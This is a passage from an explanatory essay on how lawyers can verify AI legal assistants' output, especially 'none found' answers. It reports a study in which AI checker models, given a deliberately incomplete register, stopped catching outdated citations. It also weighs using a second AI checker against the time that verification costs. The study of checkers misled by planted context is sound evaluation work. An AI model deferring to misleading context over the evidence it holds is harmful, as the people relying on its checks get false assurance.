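A second tool is more useful if it doesn't start from the first tool's conclusion. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this kind of influence in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using internet technical standards, which newer documents often replace. AI checkers had to detect when an answer cited an outdated standard, given the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old document and its replacement.

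In some runs they also received a line from a register of replacements. The researchers had deleted half of the register's entries, so for 24 outdated documents the line wrongly listed the document as still in force.

| Checker | Errors caught from the texts alone | Errors caught with the incomplete register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
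| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The extra information made every checker worse, even though they still had the texts that could have corrected it. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. After a warning that the register was incomplete, every model except Gemma caught most of the errors it had stopped catching, but some false alarms also returned.

Shah and colleagues tested four models on one small collection and do not claim that AI checkers in general defer to such registers. Nobody knows whether "no request found" in a search log would have the same effect on a legal assistant. Still, attorneys can easily leave the first answer out of the second prompt and describe any inventory or search log as incomplete.

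Using a checking model from another company may help, but that model can still be wrong. Yuan and Wang (2026), in *L-MARS*, had a Google model check the citations in legal answers written by an OpenAI model. They compared its verdicts on a sample of 65 with those of a person who hadn't seen them. Agreement fell below the minimum they had set in advance.

Two products from different companies can also share a weakness. If both search the same extracted text, neither will find a screenshot that the software never converted. They may even run on the same underlying model. A second tool adds the most when it works from the original files, extracts its own text, searches differently, and is given a neutral question. Under the figures assumed in the earlier probability calculation, a second "none found" from a tool whose searching and reading errors were independent would lower the chance of a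 missed request from about 10 percent to 3 percent. If the second tool repeated the first one's mistakes, the chance would stay at 10 percent. A plain word search and a person reading the text thread are therefore probably better second checks than another chatbot.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

Checking a single sentence in a motion with all eight steps takes a lot of work. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the more efficient AI makes lawyers, the more they need to check its output by hand, so its net value to them is often negligible. His reasons are that AI models have no grasp of whether something is true, that lawyers can't see how a model reached its answer, and that lawyers owe strict duties of honesty to the court. In a commentary on the paper, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis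 and applies it to document review as well as research and drafting.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal site Slaw, objects that lawyers have always checked the work of junior colleagues, and that editing and verifying a decent draft is quicker than writing one. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes, but it gives no timings either. The Minnesota trial gives the critique some support. Students who used AI finished their first memos sooner even though they were told to check its work, but they had only 12 pages to check it against.

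A stronger reply to Yuvaraj is that checking a lead usually takes far less time than finding it. If the assistant had returned the text message, the lawyer could have opened it, read the thread and confirmed the date in five minutes. Finding it by reading the record at 100 pages an hour could have taken him up to 40 hours. Even if nine out of ten leads were worthless, he could check ten in less than an hour. For the same reason, a citation checker can be worth running even if it raises many false alarms. In the test by Liu and colleagues, AI checkers found more than ten real citation typos in briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022.

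When the assistant answers "none found", the attorney has no cited passage to look up. The only complete check is to read all 4,000 pages, which takes the same 40 hours it would have taken without the assistant. A reader commenting on the Slaw critique says that invented cases can also take a long time to rule out, because nobody will ever find them, and adds that checking must cover what AI omits as much as what it includes.

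So Yuvaraj's hypothesis holds for a lawyer who must be certain that nothing is there. But even before AI, most lawyers would have searched for likely words, read the important files and accepted some risk rather than read every page. For them, the assistant is one more search that might find something the others missed, and it saves time only if they would otherwise have read more. If the eight steps take the employer's lawyer ten hours, he avoids 30 hours of reading but could still be wrong.

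The more a motion depends on the claim, the more time the check is worth. For a background sentence in a motion that would succeed on other grounds, ten hours may be excessive. If the whole motion depends on the absence of a request, 40 hours may be justified, and a lawyer who doesn't have that time can choose an argument that would still hold if a message containing the request were found.
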